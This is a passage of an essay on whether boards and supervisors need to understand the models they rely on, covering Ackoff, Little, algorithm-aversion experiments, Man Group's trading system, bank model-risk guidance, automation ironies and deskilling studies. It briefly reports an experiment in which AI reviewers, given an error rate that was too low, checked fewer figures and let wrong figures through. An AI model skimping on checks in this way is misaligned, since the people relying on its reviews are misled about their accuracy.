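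Bennis, who studied organizations at MIT, doubted that so much understanding was necessary. He had seen teachers and students, and researchers and managers, work together well without it because they trusted each other. He suggested that mutual understanding matters more the more a problem involves human values. By that test, a bank could leave its analysts to decide when to refill cash machines, but not which loans to refuse. Bennis relied on his own observations, though, and did not explain how a manager who trusts an analyst would find out if that trust was misplaced.

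Later surveys mostly favoured Churchman and Schainblatt. Dyckman (1967), in *Management Implementation of Scientific Research*, found that a large majority of managers and researchers wanted one or both sides to improve their understanding. He thought trust and better communication might be enough in the short run but not the long run. Duncan (1974), in a paper also called *The Researcher and the Manager*, reported that both groups rejected separate functions. These surveys measured opinion, so they cannot show that companies did better when their managers understood the analysts.

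### A stock system that nobody questioned

In *Management Misinformation Systems*, Russell Ackoff (1967), a founder of operations research in the United States, attacked the belief that managers need to know only how to use an information system, not how it works. He saw this belief tested when the chairman of a medium-sized company asked him for help. About a year earlier, one of the company's divisions had spent some $2 million on computer equipment to control its stock, and it now wanted newer equipment at several times the cost. The chairman admitted knowing nothing about such equipment.

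After a long briefing, Ackoff asked for a list of parts whose stock had been above the new maximum when the system started. He took the first part on the list and plotted its stock level from old daily reports. The computer had reordered the part as soon as stock fell to the maximum, instead of waiting until it fell to the much lower reorder point. The designer said that Ackoff had found one of the system's few errors by luck, but the program had confused the two levels for more than half the parts on the list. Ackoff then checked parts that workers used only together, such as matching nuts and bolts. For more than half of these pairs, the records showed that very different numbers of the two parts had left the store.

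By the end of the day he had estimated that the system was costing almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced. At that rate, the losses would equal the price of the equipment in a little over 13 months. He wrote that the managers could have asked the same questions but felt incompetent to do so, and that they would never have let a manual system get so far out of control.

Ackoff could recognise a wrong result without reading the program because he knew what a stock system was for. Executives can often learn what a system is for, and that may be all they need when errors are visible. It helps less with the lender's credit model, because nobody can tell just by looking at an estimated default risk of 9% that it should have been 6%.

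Ackoff did not think managers needed more to read. He had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages circulating among them. He and his colleagues also had writers cut eight academic articles to two-thirds and one-third of their length, and write an abstract of each. Students then took tests on them. With the four better articles, students who read the one-third version did as well as those who read the full text, while those who read only the abstract did worse. With the four weaker articles, students who read only the abstract scored highest. Only two students read each version, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the view that reports to a board can be cut a lot without harm, up to a point.

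### Little's six requirements and what they cost

John Little, who built marketing models at MIT, began *Models and Managers* (Little, 1970) by complaining that managers almost never used the models that management scientists built. He argued that for managers to use a model, it had to be simple, robust, easy to control, adaptable, complete on the issues that matter, and easy to communicate with. In *Comments on "Models and Managers"* (Little, 2004), he recalled that managers tended to reject black boxes and return to very simple ideas of their own, often thinking about one variable at a time.

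His example was a model for setting advertising budgets. In a simplified version, suppose a product manager expects a market share of 10% with no advertising, 25% with the present budget, 28% with half as much again, and never more than 40%. These four judgements fit the formula

market share (%) = 10 + 30 × a ÷ (1 + a)

where a is the budget as a multiple of the present one. Doubling the budget would give a share of 30%.

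The formula is simple because it leaves out prices, competitors and the season, so it is less accurate when they matter. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) compared models that infer a customer's rating from a written review. Less interpretable models generally but not always predicted better. Simplicity can also improve a forecast. Ackoff described an oil company whose market researchers used about thirty-five variables to predict sales at new service stations. Another team then made better predictions from traffic flow alone.

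Little used "robust" to mean that a user should find it hard to get absurd answers from a model. The curve always keeps the predicted market share between 10% and 40%, whereas a straight line through the manager's last two judgements would predict 103% at fourteen times the present budget. But those limits also make the curve wrong if a competitor's new product pushes the share down to 7%.

A model is easy to control if the manager can work out which inputs would produce a desired result. Models in which small changes have large and irregular effects are not easy to control, even when the market behaves that way. Easy control also lets managers choose inputs that support a conclusion they have already reached, which Stuart Dreyfus said experienced managers do when they choose weights.

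Updating a model with new information usually makes it more accurate. But if analysts adjust it to every month's figures, they will also fit it to random variation, and what executives have learned about the model will go out of date.

Completeness can conflict with simplicity. Little wanted a model to include every important effect, even if someone had to guess its size. Leaving an effect out is the same as guessing that it is zero, but a bad guess can do more harm than leaving it out. In 2004 he reported that people using models with such guesses made better decisions in two field experiments and one laboratory study, but worse decisions on average in another set of laboratory experiments.

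The last requirement is that a manager can change an input and quickly understand the new output. In 1970, this ruled out slow calculations. Computers are now fast enough that a model can meet the requirement with little loss of accuracy.

Little's later article also includes an exception from Marshall Fisher, who had built models for deliveries and shop stock. Fisher found that companies could run a complex model, such as one that planned delivery routes overnight, as a black box if it was very accurate, had passed a trial period and worked without a manager. When a manager had to approve each recommendation, simple, transparent models always did better. Most of his failures came from giving managers sophisticated recommendations that they did not understand and would not carry out.

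Some managers do not know that they are relying on a model, so they are unlikely to ask for an explanation of it. By the 1980s, data companies were selling supermarket suppliers figures such as price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to a change in price). Analysts had to model shoppers' behaviour to calculate these figures, but Little noticed that managers called them "data".

### When people accept an algorithm's advice

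Little and Fisher were describing their own clients, and later experiments give a more complicated picture. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a person. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. They seemed to forgive human mistakes more easily than the model's.

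In a later set of experiments, the same researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts of students' test scores. About a third of those who had to accept the forecasts unchanged chose the model, compared with about three-quarters of those who could move each forecast by up to ten percentile points. More participants accepted the model when they had a little control over it, without needing to understand it any better.

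Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm appreciation*. In six experiments, people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Unlike many of Dietvorst's participants, they had not first watched the algorithm make mistakes. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than other people did, and this made them less accurate. Executives may show either tendency. Their experience may make them sceptical, and they often first hear of a model when it has failed. But they may put up very little resistance to a model presented with a good summary and no visible errors.

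In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied real decisions at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, where employees decided how many of each product to send to each shop. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the employees made half of these decisions with advice from a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, and the other half with advice from a learned model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

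The employees accepted the learned model's advice more often, and the researchers' 31 interviews with 14 members of staff suggested why. If a shop sold 12, 6 and 6 bags in the last three weeks, most recent first, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average recommends 9 bags. An employee can see that the 12 raised the recommendation, decide that a local festival must have caused it, and send 6 instead. The researchers called this overconfident troubleshooting, because employees believed they understood the causes of sales better than they did. When the two algorithms were about equally good, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

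Employees could not pick apart the learned model in this way. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from opacity alone. The employees were also not executives, and each decision was small. Still, the study is evidence against the assumption that people use a system better once they can see how it works. Employees who understood the simple average could dispute its grounds, as the critics want, but their objections were often wrong.

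Results may persuade people more than explanations do. In an experiment with a repeated prediction task, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) found that showing participants how earlier predictions had turned out increased their trust more reliably than explaining the model. Neither improved their performance much.

### Executives who ask AI, and people who would rather not know

Few experiments have tested executives. In 2025 José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders reported on more than 300 managers and executives who forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. After a first forecast, some discussed the question with colleagues and others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were worse than those of the people who had talked to colleagues. Colleagues may have helped by disagreeing, but luck may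 also explain some of the difference in accuracy, because the experiment covered one share over short periods. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because the executives had learned nothing that justified it.

The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, reports that executives often name the lack of explanations among their main concerns about AI. But people may say they want one thing in a survey and look at another when they have something to lose. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which 2,512 people recruited online acted as loan officers. They reviewed pairs of real $10,000 loan requests from unemployed borrowers. An algorithm put one borrower's default risk below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could look at an explanation, which might reveal that race or gender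 had affected the prediction.

Many participants chose not to see the explanation, and those whose bonus depended on repayment were the most likely to skip it. They were not real loan officers or directors, but executives also have bonuses that depend on results, and an explanation may oblige them to give up a profitable model. Executives can therefore continue to understand less than the model's builders, even when the builders have a good explanation ready.

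### The trading system that Man Group held back

Executives at Man Group, a London investment firm, worried about a system they could not explain. Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017) reports that around 2012, engineers at the firm's AHL unit built a learning system that found profitable trades in simulations, but they could not say why it made them. Luke Ellis, a senior executive who later ran the firm, thought large clients would never accept "I can't tell you why" when the system lost their money. Man normally began trading with its most promising ideas within weeks, but it kept this system in testing for an extended period.

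In 2014 Nick Granger, who has a doctorate in mathematical logic, gave the system a small amount of money from a portfolio he managed. It made a profit, so he kept giving it more. By 2015 AI was contributing about half the profits of one of Man's largest funds, although it controlled only a small share of the assets.

The executives changed their minds because of the system's results, although nobody had found a general explanation of its trades. They also added safeguards. Engineers limited how much the system could risk, a person examined unusual trades before they went ahead, and a tool helped engineers work out afterwards why the system had made a particular decision. AHL's chief scientist, Anthony Ledford, helped decide which new techniques the firm would adopt, and colleagues found his reviews hard to pass.

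Increasing the money in stages limits the damage if the system is bad, but it is slow to show that the system is good. A rough rule for how long it takes to distinguish skill from luck is

years needed = (2 × typical yearly variation ÷ average yearly gain over cash)²

A strategy that gains 5% a year on average, with a typical variation of 10%, would need (20 ÷ 5)² = 16 years of results before luck became an unlikely explanation for its gains. At 10% a year, it would need four. Granger's trial had run for about two years when the system was earning half the fund's profits. The simulations covered more years, but a program that searches enough old data will find some patterns that arose by chance.

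Bloomberg describes no serious loss, so Ellis's original fear about clients remained untested. Investors also disagree about whether a good record is enough without an explanation. Hedgeweek's *Quant veteran cautions against full AI control in hedge fund trading* reports that AHL co-founder Martin Lueck will not rely on a model if its reasons for a position are unclear, particularly because such models become harder to interpret when markets are under stress. He left AHL in the 1990s partly because he already found its models too opaque. Cliff Asness of AQR Capital Management has described the industry as increasingly willing to "surrender" to machines.

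A trading firm learns every day whether it has made money, but the lender would have to wait years to see whether borrowers repaid or defaulted, so it could not gain confidence in its credit model the way Granger did.

### Effective challenge at American banks

American bank regulators tried to solve the executives' problem by making other people responsible for questioning the models. Their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models, called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limits and get it changed. These people needed incentives to object, which usually required independence from the model's builders. They also needed the competence to find faults and enough influence to get them fixed.

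All three conditions failed in Ackoff's case. The system's designers had the competence but no reason to look for faults. The managers had the influence but thought they lacked the competence. The chairman finally brought in an outsider, who challenged the system effectively.

Under this arrangement, a board needs to know that capable people have tried to find fault with the credit model, what they found, and whether anyone fixed it, but not how the model works. This is easier to explain in two pages than 100,000 fitted numbers. But the model is as opaque to the challengers as it is to the builders, so they cannot tell the board why it refused a particular applicant.

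On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced the 2011 guidance with their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Independent challenge remains a main principle, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). But RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as stating that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The people who challenge a bank's models therefore have less outside support when they want to delay a profitable one.

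The new guidance covers learned models in general but excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It would apply to the lender's credit model, but not to a language model that read the same applicant's letters and recommended a refusal. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still deal with the risks of the excluded systems themselves.

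The OCC has since filled part of the gap with a framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework covers banks' use of what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions, and has sections on human control and independent challenge. Newsroom America described it on 4 November as a resource for examiners that sets no new expectations for banks.

### A board asks why a price went up

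Suppose a chain of hardware shops uses a learned model to set prices. During a cold spell, the model raises the price of a portable heater in one town from $40 to $52. A local newspaper complains, and the board asks why. The analysts could give three kinds of answer.

A general answer would be that the model uses five years of sales to estimate how many heaters the shop would sell at each price, then picks the price with the highest expected profit. The board can judge this aim and might already object to it. But the answer would be the same for every product on every day, so the board cannot tell whether this price increase was a mistake or the right response to cold weather.

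To explain this increase, the analysts could use an attribution method and report that $8 of it came from the weather forecast and $4 from a competitor running out of heaters. The directors can then debate whether these reasons justify the increase, and some may say that the shop should not charge people more because they are cold. They still cannot judge how much the two causes depended on each other, because the method divides any joint effect between them. They also do not know how many customers went without a heater because of the price.

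The analysts might instead say that the price would have stayed at $40 if the forecast low had been 2°C instead of −10°C. A refused borrower might learn from a similar explanation that paying off some debt would help, but the board can't act on this one because it doesn't control the weather. The board also can't tell from a single comparison what price the model would set at −4°C, or whether it would price bottled water the same way in a flood.

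None of the answers compares the $52 price with the other prices the board could choose. The analysts can make that comparison using the model's sales estimates and the $24 that each heater costs the shop.

| Price | Expected sales in the week | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 80 | 16 × 80 = $1,280 |
| $44 | 72 | 20 × 72 = $1,440 |
| $52 | 56 | 28 × 56 = $1,568 |

The board can now see that limiting price increases to 10% in cold weather would cost this shop $128 a week in expected profit and put heaters in 16 more homes. Directors are well placed to decide whether that is worth it without knowing how the model works, but they need to know whether its sales estimates are reliable in a cold spell. The analysts could test this by charging different prices in similar shops. Someone should also check how many heaters the shop has, because if it has only 56, the lower price would not put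 heaters in any more homes.

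## What becomes of the people who supervise

The usual answer to the critics is that even if a board does not understand its model, an employee can check the model's decisions. The lender keeps its credit model, and a loan officer reads each recommendation and may overrule it. The critics' fifth premise is that people in this job gradually lose the attention and skill it requires.

### The ironies of automation

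Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the classic account of the problem, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper deals mainly with the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

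Experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is even harder. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching may handle the plant like a beginner. By the time operators are called on to take over, something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone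 responding to an alarm has no time for that. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of the day relied on people who had once run them manually, and that later operators would not have that experience.

Bainbridge also called the operator's job impossible because she saw a contradiction in it. A company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot follow the calculation as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the operator and the computer disagree, it is unclear why the operator should prevail.

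Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" argues that people have an impossible task when they must check a computer that was installed because it decides better than they do. This is too strong when the supervisor has information the computer lacks. A loan officer who calls an applicant may learn that the missed payment was the bank's mistake. But an officer who sees only the 300 facts the model has already used does face the problem Bainbridge described.

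### Why a sensible supervisor checks less

Supervisors may also check less because checking rarely pays. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who reviews AI drafts and wants to spend as little time as possible in total, including the time that missed errors will cost later. The best checking time per draft is

minutes of checking = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Here q is the share of drafts that contain an error, κ is the average time to find one, R is the time to repair it, and c is the time lost if nobody finds it. When q is below q†, the worker should not check at all.

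Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. Then q† is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the worker should spend about 12 minutes checking each one. If only 1% do, the worker should spend less than a minute. Errors remain in about 0.85% of the finished work in both cases, so the better system saves a lot of time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

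This result depends on the worker knowing the true error rate. If 10% of drafts contain an error and the worker believes 1% do, errors remain in about 8.5% of the finished work. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that checked financial briefs against company filings. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may respond less mechanically than a reviewer whose instructions set out all the costs.

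### Seeing the recommendation first

A loan officer who sees an estimated default risk of 9% before opening the file already has an answer in mind. The officer may then show automation bias by treating a high debt ratio as confirmation and overlooking a clean payment record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

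Supervisors may also agree with a system to protect themselves. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker of Brunel University points out that an expert who wrongly overrules an AI has to defend that choice, so agreeing can seem less risky.

The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The four that did not find it all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and studies that found the bias under those conditions found much less of it. Experiments with online workers may therefore exaggerate the problem for experienced loan officers, although an officer with a long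 queue of files also has a reason to hurry.

Some people rely on AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a loan officer usually sees the recommendation first. The experiment also did not test whether people overlook problems the system does not flag.

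### When overruling the model helps

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. If a supervisor reverses 100 of them at random, about 90 will have been right and 10 wrong, so the number of correct decisions falls to about 900 − 90 + 10 = 820. If 60 of the 100 reversed decisions were wrong, the number rises to 900 − 40 + 60 = 920. Overruling the model increases the number of correct decisions only if more than half of the reversed decisions were wrong.

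This standard is demanding even for a supervisor who seems good at the job. Suppose a supervisor recognises 80% of the model's errors but also mistakes 10% of its correct decisions for errors.

| Supervisor | Errors corrected | Correct decisions reversed | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrules | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Reverses 100 at random | 10 | 90 | 820 |
| Reverses 100, including 60 errors | 60 | 40 | 920 |
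| Recognises 80% of errors, wrongly suspects 10% of the rest | 80 | 90 | 890 |

The last supervisor does harm because the model makes nine times as many correct decisions as wrong ones, so wrongly suspecting even a small share of the correct ones leads to many bad reversals. The job also gets harder as the model improves. To do more good than harm, a supervisor has to be more than five times better than chance at picking out errors when 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and more than 50 times better when only 10 are.

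The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If leaving an error in place does four times as much harm as reversing a correct decision, overruling is worthwhile when more than one in five of the overruled decisions are wrong. A doctor might reasonably order a further test on that basis.

The research broadly fits this arithmetic. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy where the AI had been better than the people, and improved it where the AI had not. This doesn't establish Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that better models may lead to worse outcomes. People who make 920 correct decisions with a model that would make 950 alone are getting worse results than it would alone, but they may still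 be doing better than they did with an older model.

To overrule a model well, a supervisor must be able to tell where it fails. Feedback would help, but loan officers get little of it because they never learn which of the model's refusals they were wrong to uphold.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without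 AI before the system was introduced with those done without it afterwards.

In the three months before the AI system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. On days with AI the figure was 25.3%, better than without it in the same months but no better than before the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI if the doctors in them have already become worse at working without it.

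The fall in detection rates may have had other causes. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have missed more because they were busier. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that three months was a very short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, and that they may only have changed their habits. The largest falls were at the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the overall fall.

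Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Among the experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. Neither group's share differed significantly between the first and last periods. However, three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so the study could have missed a modest change.

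Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their lapse might have disappeared if they had stopped using it altogether. A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection did not decline over the 2,356 colonoscopies analysed from the other rooms. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes that the study covered 53 doctors and was not randomised. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

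The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one, which is weak evidence for a general claim that AI makes experts worse. Even if the Polish result reflects a change of habit rather than a loss of skill, it matters to patients, because a doctor who pays less attention on days without AI will miss adenomas.

### Programmers who never learned the tool

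Bainbridge worried that later operators would never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something close to this. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python tool for running several tasks at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

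The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as a 17% gap, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs when reviewing an AI's work. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone.

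Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
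| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The first and last groups both let the AI write the code, and the last group spent less than five extra minutes understanding it. But the last group had only two people, and participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers may simply have been more curious or able. Random assignment supports only the overall difference between people with and without AI.

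More than half the participants had at least seven years' experience, so the result is not limited to beginners. But the experiment involved a new tool and a quiz taken straight afterwards. It did not measure whether the programmers forgot what they already knew, or how many errors they would have caught in an AI's code at work.

### Approval and understanding

Even a skilled supervisor may understand nothing about a decision if the job requires only a signature. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, distinguishes oversight that requires a person to approve an output from oversight that requires understanding. Anyone can satisfy the first kind by pressing a button. Some coding tools, for example, prompt a programmer to allow or deny a command when there is no realistic way to assess its consequences in time. The second kind requires a record of the reasons that another person could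 check.

Lumbroso proposes that every important decision come with a statement of what would have changed it. The lender's language model might recommend refusal, with a note that it would have recommended acceptance at a debt ratio of 40%. If someone else reruns the application at 40% and the model still recommends refusal, the stated reason needs investigating. The lender could ask the same of its loan officers, since an officer who cannot say what would have changed their decision would probably have approved any recommendation.

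The proposal has little evidence behind it so far. Lumbroso describes three software projects of his own, which he calls illustrations, and contrasts them with a study of criminal sentencing in Virginia. Judges there saw a ticked box recommending an alternative to prison for low-risk, nonviolent offenders. They could follow the recommendation or ignore it without giving a reason. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score, a gap that no single case file would have revealed. The study does not show that the risk score widened the gap, and Lumbroso accepts that requiring reasons might not have narrowed it, since people can invent reasons for a decision they have already made.

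Many governments treat a human reviewer as a safeguard. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although most research suggests that they cannot reliably do this. Requiring human review then creates a false sense of security. Agencies can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will review its output, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

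Green would require agencies to justify their use of an algorithm in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm. The studies of experts doing familiar work suggest that Green's general verdict on human reviewers may be too harsh. But they don't weaken the proposal, because an agency whose reviewers catch errors could show that.

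### What might help supervisors

Having supervisors decide before they see the machine's answer is one of the best-supported interface changes. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced over-reliance, although participants preferred designs that did not require it. Deciding first would also take up much of the time that automation was meant to save. Bainbridge described a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

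Adding an explanation to the screen is less promising. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Lumbroso reports that in later work with language models, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. A loan officer might therefore gain more from a link to the bank statement that shows the missed payment than from a chart of which facts mattered most.

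Bainbridge suggested that operators keep up their skills by running the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she thought they should teach general strategies for solving problems. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She did not test these suggestions. A bank could do something similar by having its officers decide some applications each week without the model.

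Supervisors also need a manageable workload. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops where psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases or worked out where the AI tended to go wrong. Faas and colleagues used findings like these to make twelve recommendations for designing interfaces, but the workshops did not establish that following them would help people catch more errors.

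An organization can also measure how often its system is wrong and tell the supervisors, so they don't have to guess how much checking it needs. Lijo calculates how much evidence would justify stopping the checks altogether. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, a reviewer would have to examine 352 drafts in full and find no errors.

The lender cannot audit its refusals this way, but it could lend to a small random sample of the people its model refuses. It would lose money when some of them defaulted, but after a few years its loan officers would have evidence about which kinds of applicant the model wrongly refuses.

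## Whether a reliable decision also has to be understood

If the lender gives loans to a random sample of the people its model refuses, it will learn how often the model is wrong, but not why the model refused any of them. The critics' sixth premise is that such a record can't be enough, because nobody can properly judge or correct a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The most general reply is that a good record often is enough, and that we already accept decisions that doctors and judges could not fully explain.

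### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In a 2019 essay on medical AI, the philosopher Alex John London answered people who argued that medicine should give up accuracy, if necessary, to avoid models whose advice cannot be explained. He said this demand suits structural engineering, where people understand most of the causes at work and can explain why a bridge will carry its load, but that medicine is often different. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century without being sure why it works.

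Doctors have also acted on convincing explanations that were false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, expecting the supplements to protect them. More of them developed lung cancer, and more died, than in the comparison group.

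London's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Where people know little about the causes, an explanation may be plausible and wrong.
2. A careful test can show that a method works even if nobody knows why.
3. Choosing a less accurate method leads to missed diagnoses and needless tests.
4. Doctors should therefore accept an opaque model for any task at which tests have shown it to be better than the alternatives.

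London called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless it brings benefits that make up for the lost accuracy. In return, he asked for extensive testing. He wrote that regulators should approve a model for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific illness, and that developers should test it on data from different places and compare it with existing care in trials that measure patient outcomes.

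A model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why testing matters. Epic, which sells record-keeping software to American hospitals, supplied the model. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. They compared its alerts with what happened to the patients and didn't need to explain any of the alerts.

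The pneumonia model that rated asthma as a sign of low risk is a harder case for London. He answers that hospitals should use a model only for decisions on which it has been tested. But doctors spotted this danger by reading a model, and a trial would probably have revealed it only after some patients with asthma had gone home and gotten worse.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) argues that London's accusation of lethal prejudice could also apply to a preference for accurate black boxes, because a model helps patients only if doctors use its output well. Experiments can test whether doctors use readable models better, and at Tapestry the staff made better use of the opaque model. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman found the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

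### Whether people explain themselves any better

A loan officer may tell a rejected applicant that the debt ratio was too high when the real reason was the applicant's unshaven, dishevelled appearance. The officer may not be lying, because people are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use such cases to argue that critics hold software to a standard that people don't meet.

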